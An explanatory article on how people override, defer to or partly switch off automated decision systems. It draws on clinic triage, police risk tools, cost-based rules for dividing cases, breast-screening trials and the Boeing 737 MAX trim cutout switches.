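# Partial disablement and human override in automated decision systems

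## What are human override and partial disablement?

Human override and partial disablement are two ways for people to take back some of the work they have handed to an automated decision system. An *automated decision system* is software that produces a decision, score or ranking about a case, using written rules or a trained model. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also covers fixed-rule systems that don't use AI. *Human override* means that a person replaces the system's result in one case. *Partial disablement* means switching off the system for one function, group of cases, place or period while the rest keeps running. *Full disablement* means switching off the whole system.

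Imagine a clinic where patients describe their symptoms on an online form. The clinic's software reads the form, gives each patient an urgency level from 1 (see today) to 4 (see within the month), and books an appointment to match. The sorting half of this is *triage*, the ordering of cases by urgency or need. On an ordinary day 200 patients pass through and nobody on the staff touches either half. When something looks wrong, the staff could do four quite different things:

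- Change one patient's result. The software has put a man with a headache at level 3. A nurse who happens to ring him hears him slurring his words and moves him to level 1. This is an override, and it rests on *private information*, a fact about the case that the person knows and the system does not receive. The form has no box for how somebody sounds.
- Send all children to a nurse. Suppose the supplier tested the software only on adults. Children then fall outside its *validated range*, the kinds of cases on which anyone has tested its performance, and the clinic stops using it for them. Adults notice no difference.
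- Switch off booking but keep sorting, perhaps because the software has started to double-book. The urgency levels still appear on the receptionist's screen, and the receptionist picks the slots.
- Switch off everything. Patients ring up, and the receptionist takes them in the order they call.

The rule about children and the switch for booking are both partial disablements. In either case something else has to decide what the software no longer decides. That is the *fallback*: the nurse for the children, the receptionist for the bookings. It is easy to forget, and it limits how much good a switch can do. A clinic that let its last triage nurse go gains little from the power to send children to one. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency for turning an AI component on and off while a system runs, lists this among the drawbacks: performance depends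 heavily on the quality of the non-AI components. (CSIRO itself uses "fallback" more narrowly, for a mechanism that reverses a decision after the system has carried it out.)

Different people may hold these powers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set of interventions for software that reads medical scans. The radiologist overrides a single output. A governance committee limits the software to certain patient groups. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected indications (the medical reasons for ordering a scan) and reports the problem to the vendor.

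In their hiring example, software scores recorded job interviews. It transcribes poorly when the audio is bad, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. The hiring manager may ignore one applicant's score, and technicians or compliance officers may stop the scoring module altogether. The example lists no option in between, such as turning off scoring only for the kind of recording the module handles badly, so a manager who wanted that would have to override the scores one applicant at a time.

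*Deferral* means sending a case to a person instead of letting the system decide. Unlike an override, it happens before there is any result. The clinic's rule about children defers every child, but software can also defer individual cases as they arrive, according to a rule for dividing the work. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system, which should hand over a file if the income records conflict with the declared income. It also warns against assuming that this happens automatically, since a system may register high uncertainty and decide the case anyway if nobody has built a mechanism for handing it over.

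### How a disablement can be partial

The simplest way to disable part of a system is to turn off some of its functions. The clinic, for example, turns off booking and leaves triage on. CSIRO gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which has several driver-assistance features that drivers can turn on or off during a journey.

A disablement can also apply to a group of cases, as with the children. The group might be defined by age, diagnosis, language or type of claim, but the software or the front-desk staff must be able to identify it before the result comes out. If no field on the form records whether a patient is pregnant, the clinic cannot switch off triage for pregnant patients without first changing the form. CSIRO describes a built-in "guard" that activates the AI component only under predefined conditions, such as within its boundaries of competence, which amounts to a standing disablement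 for all cases outside those conditions.

Override and disablement can likewise be limited by place or time. In an air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, controllers and supervisors may immediately override or ignore the AI's recommendations in their own sector, the block of airspace they are responsible for. A clinic with two branches could turn off triage at one of them, or at both for the week after a software update. But CSIRO cautions that repeatedly switching the AI on and off may harm performance in a system that works in or near real time.

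Unlike limits on where the software runs, a limit on direction restricts how a person may change its results. If the clinic's nurses may move a patient to a more urgent level but never to a less urgent one, they can correct a rating they think is too low but not one they think is too high. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a victim of gender violence will suffer another attack. Officers using the earlier version could raise the risk level by hand, according to both AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022).

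Probation officers in San Luis Obispo County, California, may ask to override an offender's risk score in either direction. The county Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* calls this an "over/underride" and requires the officer to email a supervisor with a justification and a recommended level of supervision. The supervisor must approve the change and record it.

### Binding results, advisory results and stops

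Staff must apply a *binding result* but may depart from an *advisory result*. *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the Spanish Ministerio del Interior's protocol for the current version of VioGén, makes the same distinction in different terms. It calls a risk assessment "actuarial" if professionals cannot change the level that the algorithm produces, and "semi-actuarial" if they can. The ministry classes both of VioGén's police forms, the first assessment and the periodic follow-up, as semi-actuarial. The officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the software. The distinction also applies to systems without machine learning. The ministry states that VioGén uses none and that its cut-off points do not change as it runs.

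Hampshire and Thames Valley Police in England have planned another advisory arrangement, for grading risk in domestic abuse cases. The tool gives the supervising officer its grading and information about how it generated the score, when the officer would be deciding the grading anyway.

Whether a result is advisory in practice depends on more than the written rule. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers were allowed to override the category, but the EDPS recounts that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In those managers' offices, the category was binding in practice.

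The *override rate*, the share of results that people replace, is only weak evidence of how well human review works. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which Spanish officers kept VioGén's automatic result in 95% of cases, an override rate of about 5%. The Markup gives the same 95% figure, from a report by the auditing group Eticas that relied on limited data. Such a low override rate could mean that the software was nearly always right, or that the officers showed *automation bias*, the tendency, studied in experiments, to accept a system's result when other evidence shows it is wrong.

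So far the person has been correcting the software, but a stop is a way for the software to restrain the person. Say the clinic's receptionist tries to book a patient with chest pain for next week. A *soft stop* shows a warning that the receptionist can bypass, usually by giving a reason. A *hard stop* blocks the booking, with no way for the receptionist to bypass it.

Medical writing uses the terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge the alert. A hard stop cannot be passed by the user alone, but it may be passed after significant action, such as a call to a pharmacist or a specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, which draws on interviews with prescribers and administrators, uses "hard stop" for any alert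 the prescriber must respond to before moving on. Many of those alerts would be soft stops under the first definition. Two hospitals that both report "hard stops" may therefore give their doctors very different amounts of freedom.

### Stages and levels of automation

A process can be partly automated. At a clinic, for example, software can handle some of the triage while a receptionist does the booking. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

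The model's degrees of automation are based on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 10, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

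The clinic's software normally runs all four stages by itself. Switching off booking lowers the level of automation only at the last stage. The software still collects the answers, analyses them and picks an urgency level, but the receptionist books the appointment. The clinic could also keep booking on and require a nurse to approve each appointment (level 5), or let each appointment go out after ten minutes unless a nurse objects (level 6). If the nurse is too busy to look at the screen, patients get no appointment under the first version and whatever appointment the software chose under the second, although managers might describe either version as having a person in charge.

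The model is more useful for describing automation than for predicting its effects. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stressed that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing them, so a designer cannot lower the level of automation at one stage and expect staff to work as before. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in a reply to the automation researcher Kaber. They agree with much of Kaber's criticism, including that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that their predictions can fail to match what happens in real ones.

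### The two errors

At any stage and with any switch, an arrangement can fail by leaving a wrong result in place or by replacing a right one. These failures roughly match what Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call "misuse", which is relying on automation too much, and "disuse", which is neglecting it when it would have helped.

Overrides can correct the software's errors but also add new ones, as some invented numbers for the clinic show. The software assigns the wrong level to 10 of the day's 200 patients. A nurse reviews all 200 results and changes 14, correcting six wrong levels and spoiling eight right ones. The nurse has caught most of the software's errors, but four remain and eight are new, so the clinic ends the day with 12 wrong results instead of 10. A second nurse also changes 14 results, the same override rate of 7%, but corrects nine and spoils five, which leaves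 six wrong.

In general, let *e* be the share of the system's results that are wrong, *h* the share of those that the person corrects, and *f* the share of right results that the person spoils. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 5% of results are wrong and the nurse corrects 60% of those, overrides reduce the total number of errors only if the nurse spoils less than about 3% of the right ones. If the supplier improves the software until only 1% of results are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.6%. A person therefore has to be more selective when overriding a more accurate system, or the overrides won't help.

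Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work in similar terms, as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to step in. A nurse who steps in on weaker evidence will correct more wrong levels but also change more right ones, and waiting for stronger evidence has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, the nurse needs better cues or a better reading of them, which is why the slurred speech on the phone is valuable.

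Prescribing software has had problems both when alerts were hard to override and when clinicians overrode them often. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, notes a case in which a near "hard stop" led to clinically important delays in treatment, an example of the harm that can follow when a wrong result isn't overridden. The same review cites van der Sijs and colleagues, who reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts are clinically irrelevant, so many of those overrides were probably right, but a doctor who dismisses alerts at that rate will probably dismiss some that mattered.

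The two errors also differ in severity. If the clinic sees a sore throat today that could have waited, it loses an appointment, but if it books a child with meningitis for next week, the child may die. For triage, this is a fairly strong argument for letting nurses raise an urgency level but never lower it. The drawback is that nurses can't correct over-cautious results, so today's appointments fill up with people who could have waited.

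## Which cases should the automation decide?

The two nurses in the clinic example each checked all 200 results to look for ten errors. The clinic could save most of that work by dividing the patients beforehand, letting the software decide some and deferring the others to a nurse. Comparing average accuracy shows whether to keep the software or the nurses if the clinic can keep only one, but it is little help in dividing the patients. A system may have a good average and still do terribly on a small group of cases, or have a poor average despite being excellent on most of them.

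Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases of three kinds, and knows how often the system and a member of staff get each kind wrong:

| Group | Cases | System errs in | Person errs in | Errors if the system decides | Errors if a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 1% | 4% | 7 | 28 |
| B | 200 | 8% | 6% | 16 | 12 |
| C | 100 | 40% | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.3% | 5% | 63 | 50 |

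In group A, which is most of the work, the system makes a quarter as many errors as people do. If the system decides group A and people decide B and C, the total falls to 7 + 12 + 10 = 29 errors. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would leave the system off and miss this reduction.

The averages can also mislead in the other direction. If the supplier halved the system's error rate in group C to 20%, the system would make 43 errors to the person's 50, and a reader comparing only the totals in the bottom row would automate everything. People should still decide group C, because they would be wrong half as often as the system there, and the split would still produce only 29 errors.

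### Counting the person's time

Let *m*(*x*) be the expected cost of error if the system decides case *x*: the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm that would follow. Let *h*(*x*) be the same thing for a person. (The *h* in the earlier formula for overrides was something else.) Finally, let *c* be the cost of the person's time on one case, in the same units. Case *x* then adds *m*(*x*) to the total cost if the system decides it and *h*(*x*) + *c* if a person does. As long as the choice in one case has no effect on the others, the office gets the lowest total by picking the smaller number every time. So the system should decide case *x* only if

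*m*(*x*) ≤ *h*(*x*) + *c*

The figure of 29 errors doesn't account for the time people spend on reviews. Suppose each review counts as 0.03 errors, so that about 33 reviews count as one error. In group B, the system's 0.08 is now lower than the person's 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, so the group moves back to the system. Group C stays with people, since the system's 0.40 is far more than their 0.13. The total is 33 errors plus 100 reviews at 0.03 each, equivalent to 36 errors. Leaving B with people would mean 29 errors plus 300 reviews, equivalent to 38 errors.

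The cheaper arrangement makes four more errors, so someone has to be willing to say that preventing four errors does not justify 200 reviews. That may be easy if an error means a letter sent to the wrong address, and very hard if it means a missed case of meningitis. The table also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Wrongly stopping a benefit and wrongly paying one do different amounts of harm to different people, so the rule compares costs rather than error rates.

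### Chow's reject option

An older version of the rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied a machine that may decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, restate the model with a penalty for answering wrongly and a fixed penalty, the "reject cost", for declining. The machine should decline whenever its expected penalty for answering is higher than the reject cost. If declining counts as 0.05 of an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 95% sure.

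This is the division rule with *h*(*x*) + *c* replaced by a single number. There is no person in Chow's model, only a price for not answering. One price works well enough if people are about equally good at everything the machine declines, and badly if the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people. Take a medical photograph so blurred that the software would get it wrong 30% of the time and a doctor 35% of the time. With a reject cost of 0.05 the photograph goes to the doctor, who costs more and does worse. (The sensible thing is to take another photograph, which is an option in neither model.)

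Many managers would struggle to say how bad a deferral is compared with an error, especially when errors and staff time are measured in different units. Franc and colleagues analyse two methods that don't require managers to state this comparison. An office can set a maximum error rate for the cases the system decides and automate as many as that allows, or it can fix the share of cases to automate and keep the errors among them as low as possible. They proved that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected error and automates those below a single cutoff. A random draw may be needed to choose among cases tied at the cutoff. A clinic that decides to automate 80% of its patients' cases has therefore implicitly set how bad it considers a deferral compared with an error, even if nobody has calculated the figure.

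### Predicting who will be wrong

To apply the full rule, an office needs estimates of *m*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) for each case as it arrives. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, showed one way to get them. (They and many later researchers call the division of cases "triage", though it has nothing to do with urgency.)

Their data were photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels from high blood sugar. Doctors grade each photograph from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a patient at grade 3 or above needs to see a specialist. The researchers trained a neural network on doctors' grades and turned its output into a yes or no on referral. They set the cut-off so that the network referred as many patients as the doctors did. For testing, they used a smaller set that many doctors had graded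 independently. Several doctors had then discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade, which the researchers treated as correct.

The researchers also trained two small networks to predict errors, using the diagnostic network's internal representation of each photograph. One predicted whether the diagnostic network's answer would differ from the doctors' grades, and the other predicted whether the doctors would disagree with each other. The researchers used the gap between the two predictions to score how much better the diagnostic network was likely to do than a doctor on each photograph, and let it decide the ones with the highest scores. The doctors spent the effort this saved on the remaining photographs, so each of those got more readings, and a majority vote decided the grade.

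Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time, the algorithm alone about 4%, and the best split of cases between them about 3.5%. A hospital that compared only the averages for doctors and the algorithm would have automated every case, with an error rate of 4%. It would have missed the gains from having doctors read the roughly 5% of photographs on which they were less likely to err than the algorithm, and from extra readings of hard ones. However, the split uses all the available readings by doctors, while full automation uses none.

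Among the easiest cases, Raghu and colleagues found a group, making up 44% of the photographs, on which the algorithm made no errors. Even a hospital that considered a machine's error many times worse than a doctor's could automate those. But in a second set of photographs, which had no agreed grades, the error-free group was much smaller, and two early mistakes in one of three training runs cut it from 24% of the set to 10%. The algorithm may well make errors on new photographs from a group where it previously made none.

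The prediction of doctors' errors was also rather indirect, because it relied on disagreement among the doctors. Disagreement shows that somebody is wrong, but if they all make the same mistake, the photograph looks easy. Sorting by the doctors' and the algorithm's actual error rates worked considerably better than sorting by the predictions, so better predictions could have improved the results a lot. An office with no data on its staff can still sort cases by the algorithm's uncertainty alone. This requires no estimate of *h*(*x*), and it also beat both full automation and doctors working alone.

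### Training a system for its share of the work

Raghu and colleagues took the diagnostic network as given and divided the cases between it and people. Suppliers usually train a model to do well on all cases, including those a person will decide. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that such a model is generally not the best one when some cases go to people.

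Training adjusts the model's parameters until no small change would lower its average error over all cases. At that point, any small change that helps with some cases does equal harm on the others. If people then take over some of the cases, the model's errors on those cases no longer matter, so a change that was not worth making before may now be a pure improvement. The exception is when the cases handed over had no net influence on the final parameters, for instance because the model was flexible enough to do as well as possible on every case separately.

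Okati and colleagues demonstrated this with 72 artificial data points, some on a steep curve and some on a shallow one, and a model that could fit only one curve. When the model decided every case, its average squared error was 0.0053. Sending the right cases to simulated experts reduced the error to 0.0020, and retraining the model for its own share of cases reduced it to 0.0009. But combining the retrained model with the division of cases designed for the old one raised the error to 0.0031. The retrained model is bad at the cases it was meant to leave to people, so an office that buys such a model and then stops sending cases to reviewers, perhaps because they have left, could be worse off than with an ordinary model.

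They also tested the method on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and on 10,000 images of galaxies. Errors were lowest when people could decide up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies. I would not rely much on those shares to plan staffing, because the experiment did not account for people's time and treated the majority human label as correct, which makes people look more accurate than they are.

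*Learning to defer* goes a step further and trains the model and the deferral rule together. In the method of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, "defer" is simply one more possible answer, so a model that sorts pictures into ten classes gets an eleventh output. For a training example whose true class is *y*, the penalty is

−log *p*(*y*) − [expert right] × log *p*(defer)

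where *p* is the probability the model gives to each answer and the bracket is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and the model can lower its penalty only by learning the example itself. When the expert was right, deferring lowers the penalty too. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution defers a case when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the model's best answer. This is the division rule with *c* = 0, apart from ties, and they note that a cost for asking the expert is easy to add.

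The method needs records of the expert's past decisions, but not the expert's private information. If the clinic's nurses have usually been right about dizzy patients when the form was misleading, the model can learn to defer dizzy patients without any data on how they sound. But it can only separate cases that differ on the form, so the man with the slurred speech would go to a nurse only if the model deferred headaches in general.

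In a test with simulated experts and 2,000 training images, the model and expert together reached 70% accuracy with learning to defer, compared with 62% with a method that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately. With the full training set of 50,000 images, the advantage was about one percentage point. In a further test, which simulated the expert from real people's labels, learning to defer was right 96.3% of the time and the separate method 95.1%, but learning to defer sent about 48% of the images to the expert, compared with 21%. At those settings, learning to defer prevented about 0.043 errors per additional review, so it is the worse choice if avoiding a review matters more than preventing that many errors.

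Dividing the cases can also change which people the errors affect. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When the separate-confidence method divided the tweets between them, the gap was 0.449. An office that adds a fair reviewer therefore still has to check whether the combined process is fair.

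### Breast screening

Breast screening suits this approach because radiologists read huge numbers of mammograms and nearly all show no cancer. In some European programmes, two radiologists read each one independently. The software company Vara (2026) describes a system called "decision referral", which handles the examinations it is very confident about and defers the more difficult ones to a radiologist. As a "safety net", the software also makes predictions on examinations that show cancer, to avoid missing them.

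*Radiologists and AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports results for this approach on past examinations. The software alone found 84.6% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women (its specificity). The average radiologist did better on both, with 87.2% and 93.4%. Combining the two raised the figures to 89.8% and 94.4%, and the software could have cleared 63% of the examinations in one of the test sets. So software that was less accurate than the average radiologist could still improve the result by deciding the right cases, as in the worked example.

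Software that clears examinations without a radiologist can also miss cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a simulation on 30,724 Norwegian examinations in which radiologists read only those that the software rated high-risk. Human reading fell by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

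Simulations like these reuse readings that radiologists made under ordinary conditions. The largest completed randomised trial of dividing work between software and radiologists in live screening is probably MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports its final results. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a process in which software chose between one reader and two and also helped the radiologists spot cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.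 The range of uncertainty runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial ruled out the 20% increase set as its limit but did not establish a reduction.

According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, the MASAI process also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This result is strong evidence for giving some cases more human attention than others. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, it provides no evidence for leaving a case entirely to the software.

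In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, software passed low-risk screening examinations as normal by itself, and two radiologists read each of the others with its support. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto reports them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, or seven more per 1,000. Both increases came from conventional mammography, while the rates for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, were stable.

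More evidence should come from a trial of AI-assisted screening that England launched in November 2026 and that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### When the estimates are wrong

How well this division works depends on the accuracy of the estimates of *m*(*x*) and *h*(*x*). Suppose the office in the worked example believes that the system errs in 5% of group C, when the true figure is 40%. Group C then goes to the system, and even with free reviews the total is 59 errors instead of 29, which is worse than having people decide everything. The extra errors are also hard to notice, because no person looks at the cases in group C.

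This mistake is easiest to make with cases outside the validated range, where a model may give a high confidence score to something unlike anything in its training data. Scores can also be unreliable on familiar cases. Raghu and colleagues point out that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are not right 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that used satellite-type sensor images, found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class.

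A cut-off that works in testing may also need to change once the software is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to recalibrate the cut-off because the new data differed from the stored set.

 

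Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one product on the same kind of screening data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. A clinic that sends only top-scoring examinations to a second reader would therefore change how it divides the work by installing the update, even if it kept the same cut-off. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of these would not have received the extra reading.

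The person's error rate, *h*(*x*), is usually even less certain, because few offices measure it. Measuring it requires several people to decide the same cases independently, and some way to find out who was right. Okati and colleagues chose tweets and galaxies partly because these were among the only large public datasets they could find with several human answers per case. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that collecting expert answers for a whole dataset may be prohibitively expensive, and in one experiment they used a small labelled set to predict the expert's errors on the rest. An average can also hide large differences between colleagues, so the nurse on duty may be much better or worse with children than the nurses whose records produced the estimate.

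Reviewers' time is limited as well as costly, so time spent reviewing one case is not available for another. Okati and colleagues proved that the best policy under such a limit is still to send a case to a person if *m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*) is above some threshold, set so that the reviewers can keep up. If the office has time for only 150 reviews, it should start with group C, where each review prevents 0.30 errors on average, and spend the remaining 50 on group B, where each prevents 0.02. The total is then 32 errors. On a day with more hard cases than usual, the threshold has to rise or a queue will form. Finding enough staff for the fallback is a separate problem.

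Finally, people may work differently when they see only hard cases. They may tire faster without easy ones, or lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. They may also do better, because they have more time for each case. Raghu and colleagues could not test this, because they took their doctors' answers from stored grades. If the person's error rates in groups B and C doubled once the easy cases were gone, the division expected to produce 29 errors would produce 51, one more than with no automation. Moving group B back to the system would reduce the total to 43.

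Okati and colleagues called for experiments in real workplaces, and the screening trials partly meet that need. The Spanish radiologists read only the examinations that the software had not cleared, about a third of the total, and detection went up. But the software also helped them read those examinations, so the result does not show how well they would have read a stream of hard cases unaided.

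## Why can many systems only be wholly on or wholly off?

An office can divide cases between software and people only if its staff can partly switch off the software, and many systems don't allow this. The clearest physical example is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. To stop a faulty automatic function, its pilots had to give up the electric control they would normally have used to undo its effects. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

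### The 737 MAX cutout switches

An airliner's tail carries a small horizontal wing, the stabiliser. Tilting it pushes the nose up or down, and pilots adjust it throughout a flight ("trimming") so that they don't have to hold pressure on the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabiliser's back edge. On a 737, a single electric motor tilts the stabiliser. Pilots run the motor with thumb switches, and the flight computers can run it too. With the motor off, a pilot can still move the stabiliser through cables by turning a wheel beside the seat.

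The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is one way the flight computers use that motor. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order that returned the MAX to service, describes the system. If a pilot flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted raises the nose too far into the oncoming air, MCAS tilts the stabiliser nose-down. The pilot then has to pull harder to raise the nose further, as certification rules require. MCAS should never activate in normal flight, but the original version relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the air, so a fault in that sensor could activate it repeatedly.

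A pilot could override each MCAS command with the thumb switches, which took priority, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot let go. Stopping it for good meant using two cutout switches between the seats. On the previous model, the 737 NG, these did different things:

| Switches set to "cutout" | Commands from the flight computers | Thumb switches | Hand wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
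| NG, "auto" only | Off | On | Available |
| NG, "main" only | On | Off | Available |
| NG, both | Off | Off | Available |
| MAX, either or both | Off | Off | Available |

The 737 NG had no MCAS, but its "auto" switch would have blocked MCAS commands because it cut every trim command from the flight computers. The 737 MAX had no equivalent of the table's first row.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) confirms that if a pilot sets either of the MAX's two switches to cutout, both the autopilot and the main electric trim lose their connection to the motor. The FAA adds that Boeing wired the two switches in series, one as primary and one as backup. KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* reports that the switches were also physically inseparable, but neither official account supports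 this.

The MAX also restricted a second partial stop. On earlier 737s, a pilot could interrupt any automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the column. Pilots are usually pulling back when MCAS is supposed to activate, so this feature would have stopped it from working. The MAX's flight computers therefore disabled the feature during each MCAS command.

Pilots had little chance of learning about the new wiring. When the MAX entered service, an FAA board listed its differences from earlier models. According to *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019), the entry for these switches mentioned only their labels.

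### The Ethiopian Airlines flight

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Just after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. The sequence below comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), with some stabiliser positions from the preliminary report. On the stabiliser scale, 0 is fully nose-down and 4 is neutral. The aircraft took off at 5.6.

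- **05:40:00.** The flaps are up and the autopilot has disconnected. MCAS runs for nine seconds and moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1. The captain pulls on the column with a force of about 90 pounds.
- **05:40:14.** The captain trims nose-up with the thumb switches for about two seconds, which barely moves the stabiliser.
- **05:40:22.** MCAS starts again and takes the stabiliser to 0.4. Six seconds later the captain presses the thumb switches, holds them for nine seconds and brings it back to 2.3.
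- **05:40:38.** The first officer has twice suggested cutting out the trim, and the captain has agreed. At about this moment the crew sets the switches to cutout.
- **05:40:43.** The flight computer issues a third MCAS command. The stabiliser does not move.
- **05:41:47.** The captain asks whether the trim is working. The first officer says no, tries it by hand, and reports that this isn't working either.
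- **05:43:11.** The crew has been pulling with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. The recorder picks up two short thumb-switch inputs, which it can log only when both cutout switches are back on.
- **05:43:21.** MCAS starts a fourth time and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 in five seconds. The recordings end 23 seconds after it starts, and everyone on board dies.

The cutout switches did stop MCAS, as the third command shows, but they left the stabiliser well nose-down, with only the hand wheel to move it. The FAA attributes the high forces on the wheel to the stabiliser's position combined with excessive speed. The Seattle Times' *Two tragic flights, 12 problems* (2019) explains that when the pilots pulled back, the air pushing on the raised elevators put a load on the screw that tilts the stabiliser, and this resisted the wheel. The engines were still near take-off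 power, and FlightGlobal reports the French investigators' view that the crew's failure to reduce thrust made manual control extremely difficult.

After the first crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin that said, near the bottom, that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces on the column before using the cutout switches. The Seattle Times concluded that the Ethiopian crew skipped this step, but the later final report shows nine seconds of nose-up trim just before the cutout. The captain had started the step but stopped too early. At the same rate, about 11 more seconds of trim would have returned the stabiliser to 4.6, its position before MCAS first ran. The crew would then have had five seconds to reach the cutout switches before MCAS could start again.

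### Would the old switches have helped?

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that if Boeing had kept the NG wiring, it could have instructed pilots after the first crash to flip only the switch for automatic trim and keep trimming with the thumb switches. He had "no doubt" that the Ethiopian flight would then have been fine.

Boeing replied that its procedure had always been to flip both switches, so the new wiring matched what pilots already did. It had kept two switches "for commonality of the crew interface". Boeing is right about the history. A veteran 737 test pilot and Dennis Tajer, a 737 captain and spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, could think of no procedure that called for flipping only one. The FAA names the two checklists that used the switches, for a runaway stabiliser and for inoperative trim, and each called for flipping both.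 An NG crew following either checklist would therefore have lost the use of the thumb switches too.

But Lemme's argument was about a new instruction, which Boeing could have put in its bulletin if the switches had still had separate functions. The old procedure explains why the change seemed harmless when Boeing made it, but it doesn't show that the option was worthless once pilots and engineers knew about MCAS. Towards the end, the crew evidently wanted electric trim back, and the only way to get it also brought back MCAS.

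Lemme is still too certain. The thumb switches worked again for about the last 33 seconds of the flight, but the crew made only two short inputs. The aircraft was flying well above its maximum operating speed by then, and an expert told The Seattle Times that trimming may have made the plane shudder alarmingly. The old wiring would probably have helped most at 05:40:38, when the aircraft was slower and the captain had just been trimming successfully.

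When the MAX returned to service, commenters asked the FAA to require a switch that would turn off MCAS alone, or the NG's switch arrangement. The FAA required neither. Under the new design, the flight computers compare the two sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers shut down the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, for the rest of the flight, but the thumb switches keep working. The computers also limit how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can keep control with the column alone. The MAX therefore now has a partial disablement, but only the software can trigger it. If the computers miss a fault, the pilots still have only the thumb switches and the full cutout.

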